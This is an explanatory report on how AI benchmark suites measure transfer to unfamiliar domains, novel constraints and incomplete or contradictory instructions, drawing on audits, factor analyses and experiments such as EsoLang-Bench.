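# How AI evaluation suites test transfer to unseen domains and underspecified tasks

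## What a benchmark measures, and what transfer and underspecification mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring what an AI system does with them. The best-known benchmarks today test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models take in and produce text, and can operate other software when a developer connects them to it. A company that releases a new model usually publishes its scores on a collection of benchmarks, called an evaluation suite. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Customers choose between models partly by these scores, and officials consult them when they write rules.

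People then use a model for work that no benchmark contains. An accountant may need it to apply a skill that it learned mostly from computer code. This is transfer, which means using a skill from one domain to do well in a domain that the training left out. A company may have house rules that appear nowhere on the internet. Each such rule is a novel constraint, meaning a rule that is unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data. Many requests are also underspecified, meaning that they omit or leave open something the model needs to do the task as the user intends. How relevant a suite's scores are to such work depends on how each test item is scored.

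### One item, from task to score

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 tasks from two older benchmarks. They include scheduling a meeting, filling in a form and repairing broken software. One of the simplest is to count the lines in a text file and submit the count as a whole number.

The prompt is the text that gives the model its task. In this case it names the file and the tool for submitting the result, forbids the model from opening certain other material, such as credentials, and defines a line as text that ends in a newline, the invisible character that the Enter key produces. By this definition, a file that shows three lines on the screen has only two if the last one lacks its newline. Without the definition, a model would have to guess whether to include that last line, and it could fail even if it counted correctly.

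A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model the prompt and a list of available tools, runs the tool calls the model writes, and returns the results. This repeats until the model stops or the time runs out (300 seconds in AM-BENCH). Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this software an agent harness. A separate evaluation harness launches the tasks, records every step and adds up the grades. A score therefore measures the model and the agent harness together.

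The grader decides whether the model did the task correctly. For the line count, the grader is a program that makes two checks. The completion check looks for the right number in the output file and for the required steps in the record of the run. The compliance check searches that record for forbidden actions. The attempt scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise, so a model that gets the count right but opens the credentials scores 0.

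A program suits this task because there is one right number. Programs are fast, cheap and consistent, but they can reject a good answer that comes in an unexpected form. For an essay or a customer conversation, test makers often have a second language model grade the answer using written criteria. The model can grade free text, but it may grade the same answer differently on a second try, and Anthropic recommends checking its grades against those of human experts. Expert grades are the most trusted and cost the most.

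A model's results also vary from one run to the next, so evaluators repeat tasks and have to choose how to count success across attempts. If a model succeeds on 75% of its attempts, each independent of the others, it will succeed at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time, and all three times about 42% of the time.

### From items to a suite

A benchmark's score is normally the average over its items, and a suite's overall score, if it has one, is often an average over its benchmarks. An average can hide poor performance on one kind of task. For example, if one of a suite's ten benchmarks tests incomplete instructions, a model that scores 20 on that benchmark and 90 on the other nine averages 83, and it ranks above a model that scores 82 on all ten.

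Averaging also carries assumptions, as Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out. It treats every item as equally informative. It also treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus an error ε,

φ = θ + ε,

where the error is random and averages out to zero. Psychologists developed this model for human test takers, whose slips are arguably random. A language model's errors can depend systematically on how a question is worded, and a benchmark usually contains a single wording of each question. If its authors all write in one style, more questions in that style will not cancel the error. For Jo and Wilson a score is an inference about an ability, and whoever draws the inference should state the theory behind it.

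Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A problem with any of the three, or with how they fit together, weakens the claim that the benchmark measures the phenomenon. They give the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The exam's writers pick numbers that are easy to work with, so a benchmark built from its questions can't show how well a model does arithmetic with awkward numbers, however many questions it has.

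### Why a low error in one domain can hide a high error in another

A common way to test a machine-learning system is to collect a large set of examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. Because the system wasn't trained on the test examples, a good result is strong evidence that it will do well on further examples from the same source, but not necessarily that it has a general skill.

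Let P be the probability distribution behind the training examples, which assigns a probability to every pair of an input x and its right answer y. Let h(x) be the model's answer, and let the loss ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error under P is

R_P = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(h(x), y),

where the sum runs over all possible pairs. For a new distribution Q, the expected error is

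R_Q = Σ Q(x, y) · ℓ(h(x), y).

The model h is the same in both lines, and only the weights on the inputs differ. Training lowers R_P, but inputs that P very rarely produces add almost nothing to R_P, so a model can do very badly on them and still have a low R_P.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from someone's work mailbox and then has to sort their private mail. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose professional messages make up 98% of the work mailbox (P) and 20% of the private one (Q), and the rest are personal.

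| | Error on professional messages | Error on personal messages | Expected error under P | Expected error under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 2% | 60% | 3.2% | 48.4% |
| Filter B | 4% | 10% | 4.1% | 8.8% |

For filter A, the error under P is 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.0316, and the error under Q is 0.20 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.484. A test on work mail would rank A above B, but on home mail A gets almost half of the messages wrong, over five times as many as B.

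Testing A on more work messages does not show its error rate at home. The standard error of A's measured error rate is about half a percentage point with 1,000 work messages and about a twentieth of a point with 100,000, but the estimate converges on 3.2%, which is A's error rate on work mail. If the work mailbox held no personal messages, the test would give no information about how A handles them, and A's error rate at home could be anywhere between 0.4% and 80.4%.

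*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) describes the practical problem of having plenty of labelled examples from a source domain but few or none from the target domain, where the system has to work. Evaluators of language models often stay within the source domain even when they generalize. In *New Report* (February 2026), statisticians at NIST, the US standards agency, distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The distinction is useful for working out error bars, but neither quantity covers a new domain, because even generalized accuracy extends only to similar questions.

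Q can differ from P in two ways. The inputs may change while the task stays the same, as when a spam filter built for work mail is used on private mail. Or the rule that connects inputs to right answers may change, as when the same user wants the filter to catch hoaxes instead of spam. A novel constraint is a change of the second kind, but a language model usually receives the new rule in the prompt and has to apply it despite any conflicting habits from training.

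Language models learn from a large part of the public internet and much else. People outside the developer can rarely inspect this material, so they can't specify P. Whether a task is "in-distribution" (like the training material) or "out-of-distribution" (unlike it) becomes a matter of degree, and often a guess.

### Chollet's grades of generalization

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who later co-founded the prize around the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, proposed a scale that grades systems by how much novelty they can handle. At the bottom is a program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position. It never encounters anything new, so it does not generalize at all.

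Local generalization, or robustness, is the ability to handle new examples from a known distribution within a known task, after training on a dense sample of that distribution. For example, an image classifier that can sort unseen photographs of cats and dogs generalizes locally. This is the grade of generalization that a low R_P is evidence of.

Broad generalization, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a wide category of tasks without further human help, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. A household robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would qualify. Extreme generalization is the ability to handle entirely new tasks, across an open-ended range of domains, that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered before. Chollet's only examples were humans and possibly some other species.

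A task can be new to a system but familiar to the people who built it. A chess program constantly reaches positions it has never seen, but its programmers knew chess and could build their knowledge into it. Chollet calls this kind of success system-centric generalization. Developer-aware generalization is stricter and requires that neither the system nor its developers have encountered the situation before. The distinction rests on Chollet's argument that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence on its own, because a developer with enough prior knowledge or training data can give a system as much skill as they want.

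A developer can train a model for a secret test if the secret tasks closely resemble published ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how this can work. The developer has a model write new tasks in the published style, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats the process, up to millions of tasks. Every secret task may still be new to the model, but the model has practised on very similar ones, so the test measures local rather than broad generalization. The foundation concludes that private tasks should come from a different distribution than any public example. This is harder than it sounds, because a test maker cannot know what tasks developers have practised on beyond the ones it published.

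### Contamination and saturation

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) counts a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, whatever the wording. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) define contamination more broadly, as any route by which a model gets information about the answers without having the ability being tested. They argue that a private test set blocks only the most direct route, since the documents behind the questions may still be public.

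A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. Akhtar and colleagues require that the differences between the top scores be within statistical noise and that those scores be close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. A benchmark on which models outscore people isn't necessarily saturated, because those models can still differ reliably from each other.

### Three ways an instruction can fail

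The discussion so far assumes that the task is clear. If "count the lines in this file" becomes "summarise this file", the request is ambiguous, because a line count, a paragraph of prose and a list of headings could all pass as summaries. Huang and colleagues made nearly this change to their own task when they asked for a "suitable summary" of the file. For an everyday request, the sensible response is to act on the most likely reading and state it. A user who wanted something else will notice quickly and lose only a minute.

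A request can also lack information without being ambiguous. "Count the lines in the file" has one meaning, but the model can't do it if the user hasn't attached a file. AM-BENCH has another version that names the file but not what to do with it. A careful model would first look for the missing item, because if the folder contains only one file, that may be the one the user meant. If the search fails, the model should ask. Huang and colleagues define a clarification request as an explicit request to the user for information or permission that the task needs, so unspoken doubts and searches of the folder don't count.

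The instruction "reply with the number of lines and nothing else, and explain how you treated the blank ones" is a contradictory specification. Each half is clear and no information is missing, but every reply breaks at least one half. If the model follows one half without mentioning the conflict, the user may never learn that the other was ignored. The model should therefore report the conflict and perhaps suggest a way to resolve it.

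These pairings are defaults, and the stakes can override them. Let p be the chance that the model's reading is right, c the loss from acting on a wrong reading, and a the loss from interrupting the user. Asking is worthwhile when (1 − p) × c is greater than a. Suppose p is 0.9 and an interruption takes a minute of the user's time. If a wrong summary would also waste a minute, the expected loss is six seconds, and the model should not ask. If the request is to delete "the old version" and a mistake would destroy five hours of work, the expected loss is half an hour, and the model should ask even though its guess is probably right.

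A grader that checks for one correct number cannot credit any of these responses. Good test design tends to prevent this problem. Anthropic advises authors to make everything the grader checks clear from the task description. Its example of a flawed task is one that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look in one particular place. The advice is sound for measuring coding skill, but it also removes situations where a good assistant would stop and ask. A benchmark will therefore cover incomplete instructions only if its authors deliberately include them and write a grader that can recognize a good question.

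## Audits of what current evaluation suites cover

Researchers have audited AI benchmarks by reading the papers that introduce them, sorting their questions into categories, or checking whether tests with different names rank models differently. All of these audits had other aims, such as checking compliance with European law, so their categories only partly match transfer, novel constraints and incomplete instructions.

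### What benchmark authors define and check

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and a first screening by a language model left 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, one reviewer answered 21 questions.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measures what its authors say it does, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

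The choice of tasks matters more for transfer and underspecification. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 42.6% reused data from other benchmarks and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources. Exam questions seldom omit information needed to answer them. Exact match was the only metric in 40.7% of the benchmarks, so a model gets credit there for noticing missing information only if the answer key includes an answer like "cannot be answered".

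The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers independently, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample leaves out everything after 2024 and any benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so it misses newer tests such as GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work.

### What the questions are about

The Code of Practice accompanying the European Union's AI Act lists 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models should assess. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into these categories. A question could go into more than one category. Almost 60% of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 30% came from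 BBQ, a test of social bias. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with those of human experts (0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 0 is chance agreement).

In the August 2025 version of the paper, an average of 61.6% of each benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. Both averages weight the six benchmarks equally, so MMLU does not count for more because of its size.

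The category closest to transfer is the ability to "adaptively learn new tasks". Fewer than one in a thousand questions (169) fell into it, and 135 of those came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions by subject experts. The Code has no category for incomplete or contradictory instructions. The nearest is misalignment with human intent, but most of its 813 questions test knowledge of ethical theories.

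These counts depend heavily on the labelling. Gemini labelled 88,648 MMLU questions as testing hallucination, because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. It also labelled 9,502 questions, most of them plain text, as testing the processing of several kinds of media. The count of 169 is hard to check because, at that rate, the sample of 597 would contain only about two such questions, too few to show whether Gemini labels them correctly. Prandi and colleagues also excluded coding and mathematics tests, which make up much of a typical suite. Still, even if the true count were ten times 169, it would be below 1% of the questions.

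### What agent benchmarks score

An agent (a model that acts through tools) may be able to ask the user questions and get answers. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) rates 15 agent benchmarks on six axes, including control decisions, security and efficiency. A benchmark gets 2 on an axis if it scores or annotates that behaviour directly, 1 if its tasks call for the behaviour but the score does not isolate it, and 0 if the behaviour is absent.

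The control axis covers six decisions: act, ask the user, refuse, stop, confirm and recover. A typical case for asking is a request to "reschedule the meeting" when two meetings match. τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, got a 2 for control. WebArena and OSWorld, in which agents use websites and a desktop computer, got a 1 because their main result is whether the task succeeded. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, a repair counts if it passes the tests, even if the agent should have asked about an ambiguous bug report.

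A benchmark could score 2 for control by testing refusals and confirmations, so the score is weak evidence that it tests whether agents ask clarifying questions. Of the 15, only *Ask or Assume?* is specifically about whether agents ask when a software task omits something. The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and no other team has repeated them.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri gave eight models 1,342 synthetic items, once with a list of possible decisions in the prompt and once without. Removing the list could substantially change how often the models' answers matched the intended labels. A test that offers "ask the user" as an option may therefore not show whether a model would ask without seeing that option.

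In most automated tests that let the agent ask questions, a second language model plays the user and answers them. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues on τ-bench's retail tasks, in which agents' success rates differed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulated users were also more polite than real people and asked more questions. Another study that Caban cites found flawed tasks in seven of ten agent benchmarks. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. A grader with that flaw cannot distinguish an agent that rightly holds back from one that is idle.

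### Which abilities each item requires

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for rating what a question demands of a model, which sorting questions by subject does not show. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unusual the question is) and volume (how long it would take a competent person). Each scale runs from 0, for a question that makes no such demand, to 5 or more, with three examples for every level. A logic puzzle might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds.

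GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of the items, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

The ratings make it possible to express a model's ability on the same scale as the demands. Zhou and colleagues fit a logistic curve to the model's results, which has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a))),

where d is the demand level of an item, a is the model's ability and k sets how steeply success falls as demand rises. When d equals a, the model succeeds half the time. To limit interference from other demands, the fit uses only items on which no other demand exceeds d.

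Unlike an average score, an ability estimate is meant not to depend on the mix of test items. On knowledge of natural science, for example, Llama-3.1-405B had an average score of 62% and an estimated ability of 4.3. If a test maker repeated the hardest items 500 times, the average would drop below 40%, but the ability estimate would still be 4.3.

Many benchmarks match their labels poorly when analyzed by this method. Some lack sensitivity because their items span only a narrow range of the ability being tested, as Zhou and colleagues found in three tests of reasoning about time. Others lack specificity because their items also require many other abilities. For example, a set of civil-service exam questions, described by its makers as a test of logical reasoning, also places considerable demands on most of the other scales. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same research,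 the same model can score above 90% on an easy "reasoning" test and below 15% on a demanding one.

Atypicality is the closest of the 18 scales to novelty. It measures how unlikely an item is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests, but GPT-4o has to estimate this without seeing the tested models' training data. Another scale measures how much an item requires a model to recognize the limits of its own knowledge. No scale measures whether an item's instructions are complete or consistent.

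Zhou and colleagues also tested how well the ratings predict performance on unfamiliar material. For each of 15 models, they trained a simple predictor on the item ratings and the model's results, then used it to predict success on other items. They scored the predictor by AUROC, the chance that it assigns a higher probability of success to a random item the model got right than to a random item the model got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does using a model's average score as the prediction for every item.

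The AUROC averaged 0.84 for new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 when the researchers withheld whole tasks from the predictor, and 0.75 when they withheld whole benchmarks. So some information about a model carries over to a benchmark the predictor has never seen, but a good deal is lost. The withheld benchmarks were sets of written questions, like the others, so the result does not extend to work in which a user leaves things out and the model can ask about them.

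### Whether different tests rank models differently

Two tests of the same ability should rank models in roughly the same order, a property psychologists call convergent validity. Tests of different abilities should agree less, which is called discriminant validity. If a new reasoning test ranked models exactly as a vocabulary test does, there would be reason to doubt that it measures reasoning, even if its questions seemed to require it.

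In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept their makers said they measured, such as knowledge, reasoning or bias. They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four whose results were too sensitive to answer format. For each pair of the remaining 48, they computed Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which is 1 if both benchmarks rank the models identically, −1 if the rankings are reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

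Their main example is BBQ, the bias test. One of its items mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", and the last is correct. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may simply reason badly and miss that the passage doesn't say. To see which concept fits BBQ better, Desai and colleagues calculated

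T = mean |ρ(BBQ, reasoning tests)| − mean |ρ(BBQ, other bias tests)|.

BBQ's accuracy score ranks models more as reasoning tests do than as other bias tests do, with a T of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in a commercial model release. The same calculation supported the label of OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests. Comparing that label with reasoning, knowledge and comprehension in turn gave T values between −0.62 and −0.52.

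The gym item in BBQ, which was designed to detect bias, also tests whether a model recognizes missing information. A correct answer shows that the model can choose "not answerable" from a list, which is easier than pointing out the missing information in a conversation.

Across the whole sample, knowledge tests and reasoning tests often correlated as strongly with each other as with tests of their own kind. Desai and colleagues predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlate from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a score format, and format had twice the weight (0.275 against 0.138). A suite with ten differently named benchmarks may therefore contain far fewer than ten distinct measurements.

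Two good tests of a concept such as bias may correlate weakly because they measure different aspects of it, and tests of different things may correlate strongly because stronger models tend to do better on most tests. The analysis has a more basic limit for clarification requests, because Desai and colleagues excluded all multi-turn benchmarks to save computing time. This removed every test in which a model could ask a question and use the reply.

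### One general ability or several

Researchers disagree about how much of the variation in benchmark scores comes from a single general ability. In the simplest model, the standardized score of model i on benchmark j is

z_ij = λ_j g_i + e_ij,

where g_i is the model's general ability, scaled to have a variance of 1, λ_j is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and e_ij is whatever is specific to that benchmark. If the specific parts are unrelated to g and to each other, benchmarks j and k have a correlation of λ_j λ_k. Two benchmarks with λ = 0.9 would correlate at 0.81. If the observed correlations do not fit this pattern, the analyst adds more factors.

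Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reviews earlier attempts to explain benchmark results by one or more underlying factors. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor in the results of 591 models on 12 tests. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in 29 models and 27 tasks, and Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight in 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Some of the disagreement comes from the rule for when to stop adding factors. Ho and colleagues (2025) assumed a single dimension and used 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale. The research group Epoch AI bases its combined index on this method.

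Zhu's data come from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, which tests models from many developers under the same conditions, as it stood on 6 July 2026. The main analysis covers 12 benchmarks and the 96 model configurations with scores on all of them. (One model at two settings of reasoning effort counts as two configurations.) The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and Zhu kept one factor, following a stopping rule fixed in advance. The four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use did not form a separate factor.

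Zhu got a different result in a second test, hiding one of the four work benchmarks at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, once with a single factor and once with three. With linear methods, which predicted best, using three factors instead of one lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Standardized scores have a variance of about 1, so this is less than 4% of the variation between models. With decision-tree methods, the single factor did better. The leaderboard seems to contain a little structure beyond one general score.

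The general factor may also partly reflect progress over time. Developers improve many things at once, so newer models score higher on most tests, and this alone makes the tests correlate. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variance in the main factor. After removing the date trend, that factor explained 59.6% of the variance common to the benchmarks, down from 74.5%.

A strong general factor does not justify assuming that a high-ranking model will also handle incomplete instructions well, because factor analysis can find only differences that the tests measure. If no benchmark gives credit for asking for clarification, the analysis cannot reveal a separate factor for this behavior, however much models differ in it.

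### What the suites include

Prandi and colleagues reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google in 2025. All five had reported results on MMLU. GSM8K, MATH (harder mathematics problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and BIG-Bench Hard (a mix of reasoning puzzles) each had results from four companies. By July 2026, the Artificial Analysis leaderboard included harder exams and several kinds of agent task.

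The table rates benchmarks from these two sources on a 0–2 scale adapted from *AgentAtlas*. A benchmark gets a 2 if its makers deliberately built the property into the tasks and its score measures how well models handle it, a 1 if some tasks have the property but the score mixes it with other things, and a 0 otherwise. Transfer has a stricter rule because almost any new question could count as a new domain. A 1 requires tasks from a domain that earlier versions of the benchmark did not cover, and a 2 also requires a comparison with a familiar domain. Missing information and contradiction count only if a model can improve its result by pointing out the problem or asking about it.

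| Benchmark | Where it appears | What the model does | Transfer | Novel constraints | Missing information | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Company reports | Answers exam questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPQA | Both | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BBQ | Company reports | Answers questions that invite stereotypes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SWE-bench | Company reports | Repairs real software | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
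| Humanity's Last Exam | Leaderboard | Answers hard questions by experts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scientific coding tests | Leaderboard | Writes code for research problems | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-context test | Leaderboard | Finds information in long documents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IFBench | Leaderboard | Writes text that obeys unusual rules | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GDPval | Leaderboard | Produces professional documents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
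| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Leaderboard | Completes tasks on a command line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| τ³-Banking | Leaderboard | Serves simulated bank customers under the bank's policies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Several of these ratings are debatable. The 1 for Humanity's Last Exam is based on the 135 questions that Gemini labelled as requiring a model to learn something new. GDPval might deserve a 1 for novel constraints, since a professional brief can contain a client's own rules. IFBench gets a 2 because Pyatkin and colleagues built it in 2025 from constraints that the standard instruction-following test lacked, but developers have had time to train on similar ones. τ³-Banking gets a 1 for transfer because earlier tests in its series covered shops and airlines. A stricter reader could give it a 0, since developers may have trained on those tests, which have much the same format.

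The leaderboard also has a score that penalizes hallucinated answers, which rewards a model for abstaining when it lacks the answer. This does not count as missing information, because the question is complete and only the model's knowledge is lacking. A reader who counted it anyway would add a 1 to that column. None of these changes would produce a 2 under transfer or missing information, or anything above 0 under contradiction.

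### Saturation and replacement

The contents of suites change as models outgrow the tests. Akhtar and colleagues measured this for 60 text benchmarks by comparing the best model on each with the fifth best. For a benchmark with n items and scores s₁ and s₅, they calculate

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n],

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE,

S = exp(−R²).

SE estimates the noise in the difference between the two scores. The saturation index S approaches 1 when that difference is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

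The standard formula for this kind of noise divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by √n so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. This choice has a large effect. For a benchmark of 400 items on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 86%, the index S is 0.86 (high) with √n and 0.05 (low) with n. When they switched between the two versions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The ranking from most to least saturated therefore depends less on the choice of formula than the finding that about half are saturated. The formula also does not account for a test's ceiling, so S can be high when all the top models do equally badly.

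Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. This difference is not statistically significant on its own, but in a joint analysis age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula includes benchmark size. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

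Akhtar and colleagues recorded properties such as age, format and language, but did not compare the abilities that old and new tests require. The evidence on whether replacements widen coverage comes from individual cases. MMLU has four answer options per question, and its successor, MMLU-Pro, has up to ten. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding options makes a test harder without changing its cognitive demands. Similarly, they note that bundling several easy problems into one item gives a model more chances to make a mistake but requires no new ability.

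*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU with 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, which was meant to be harder. The newer models still scored markedly higher. The averages alone cannot show whether the newer models were more capable or had seen more of the test material in training.

Other additions have widened coverage somewhat. Gemini labelled 5.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam as requiring a model to learn something new, compared with 17 of the 115,700 in MMLU. Agent tests such as τ³-Banking go further, because the model has to deal with a customer and follow a bank's own policies. Yet in Zhu's data the four work benchmarks correlate with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other, so the newer tests have so far ranked models in much the same order as the exams.

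## Experiments that put a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form

In everyday arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, where each column is worth nine times the one to its right, the same digits add up to 100. The method is the same except that you carry at nine instead of ten. If a model adds almost perfectly in base 10 but often fails in base 9, it has probably learned something narrower than how to add.

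This is a matched experiment. A researcher takes a problem that models already solve, changes its notation, rules or domain, and leaves everything else alone. If a model solves a share s_F of the problems in their familiar form and s_U in the unfamiliar one, the drop is

D = s_F − s_U.

No benchmark in the previous section's table makes such a comparison, so none of them got a 2 for transfer. But D measures the effect of unfamiliarity only if the new form is no harder in any other way. Base 9 comes close to this, but most later experiments do not.

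### Earlier versions of the design

The design is older than today's chatbots. For *DomainBed* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained image classifiers on several kinds of picture, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tested them on another kind, such as sketches. Ordinary training, carefully tuned, did about as well as methods designed for unseen domains. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collected datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. In one of the ten, a classifier learns to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another. Models were typically much less accurate on new domains than on familiar ones. In both projects the researchers chose the training domains, so they knew which domains were new to the model.

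In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested language models on eleven familiar tasks in unfamiliar forms, including addition in base 9. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at addition in base 10 but much worse in base 9.

Two later tests varied the word problems of GSM8K. GSM1k (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) consists of newly written problems in the same style. Some models scored up to eight points lower on it than on GSM8K, a sign that they had trained on GSM8K's problems or close copies, but the strongest models of the time lost little or nothing. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) changed the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, and in one version added a sentence that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. The extra sentence cut accuracy by up to 65%, though OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost less than 20 points. Both tests still use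 the same kind of word problem, so a small drop on them is evidence against memorization but little evidence of transfer to a new domain.

### Eighty problems in five obscure languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026) moved much further from the familiar in *EsoLang-Bench*. They wrote 80 short programming problems and had models attempt them in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which hobbyists invented as curiosities. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in four directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Unlambda has no variables and builds everything by applying functions to other functions. Shakespeare programs look like plays whose dialogue specifies the calculations. All five can in principle express any computation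 that Python can.

The problems come in four difficulty tiers of 20 each. One easy problem is to add two integers, a medium one is to implement a simple letter-shifting cipher, and a hard one is to check that brackets balance. The extra-hard tier has classic exercises such as finding the last survivor when every Kth person leaves a circle. A program counts as correct only if its output exactly matches the expected output on all six tests.

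The simplest problem is to print a greeting. In Python, a solution is

```
print("Hello World!")
```

and in Befunge-98 it is

```
"!dlroW olleH">:#,_@
```

The computer reads the Befunge line from left to right. The part in quotation marks puts the letters on a stack (a pile where the top item is taken first) in reverse order, so that H ends up on top. The arrow sends the computer right, the colon copies the top letter, and the hash makes the computer jump over the comma. The underscore then removes the copy and checks it. If there was a letter, the computer turns left, prints the letter at the comma, jumps over the colon and reaches the arrow, which sends it right again. When the stack is empty, the underscore lets the computer continue right to the @, which ends the program. The Python program does the same thing, but its programmer doesn't have to work out the computer's path through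 the code.

Sharma and Chopra tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (at its "xhigh" reasoning setting) and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. They used five prompting strategies:

- The model gets a guide to the language and the problem, and nothing else.
- It also gets three solved examples.
- It gets the guide, and after each failed attempt it sees what its program did on the tests. It can revise up to five times.
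- A second model also reads the failed program and gives advice in words.
- One model plans the algorithm, another translates it into the language, and a third criticizes the result.

In Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini solved all 80 problems, and Qwen and Kimi solved 79. In the esoteric languages, the best result under any strategy was GPT-5.4's 11.2% in Befunge, where it solved nine easy problems with the help of test results. No model solved a medium, hard or extra-hard problem in any of the five esoteric languages, and none solved any problem in Whitespace. GPT-5.4's drop D was therefore at least 88.8 points.

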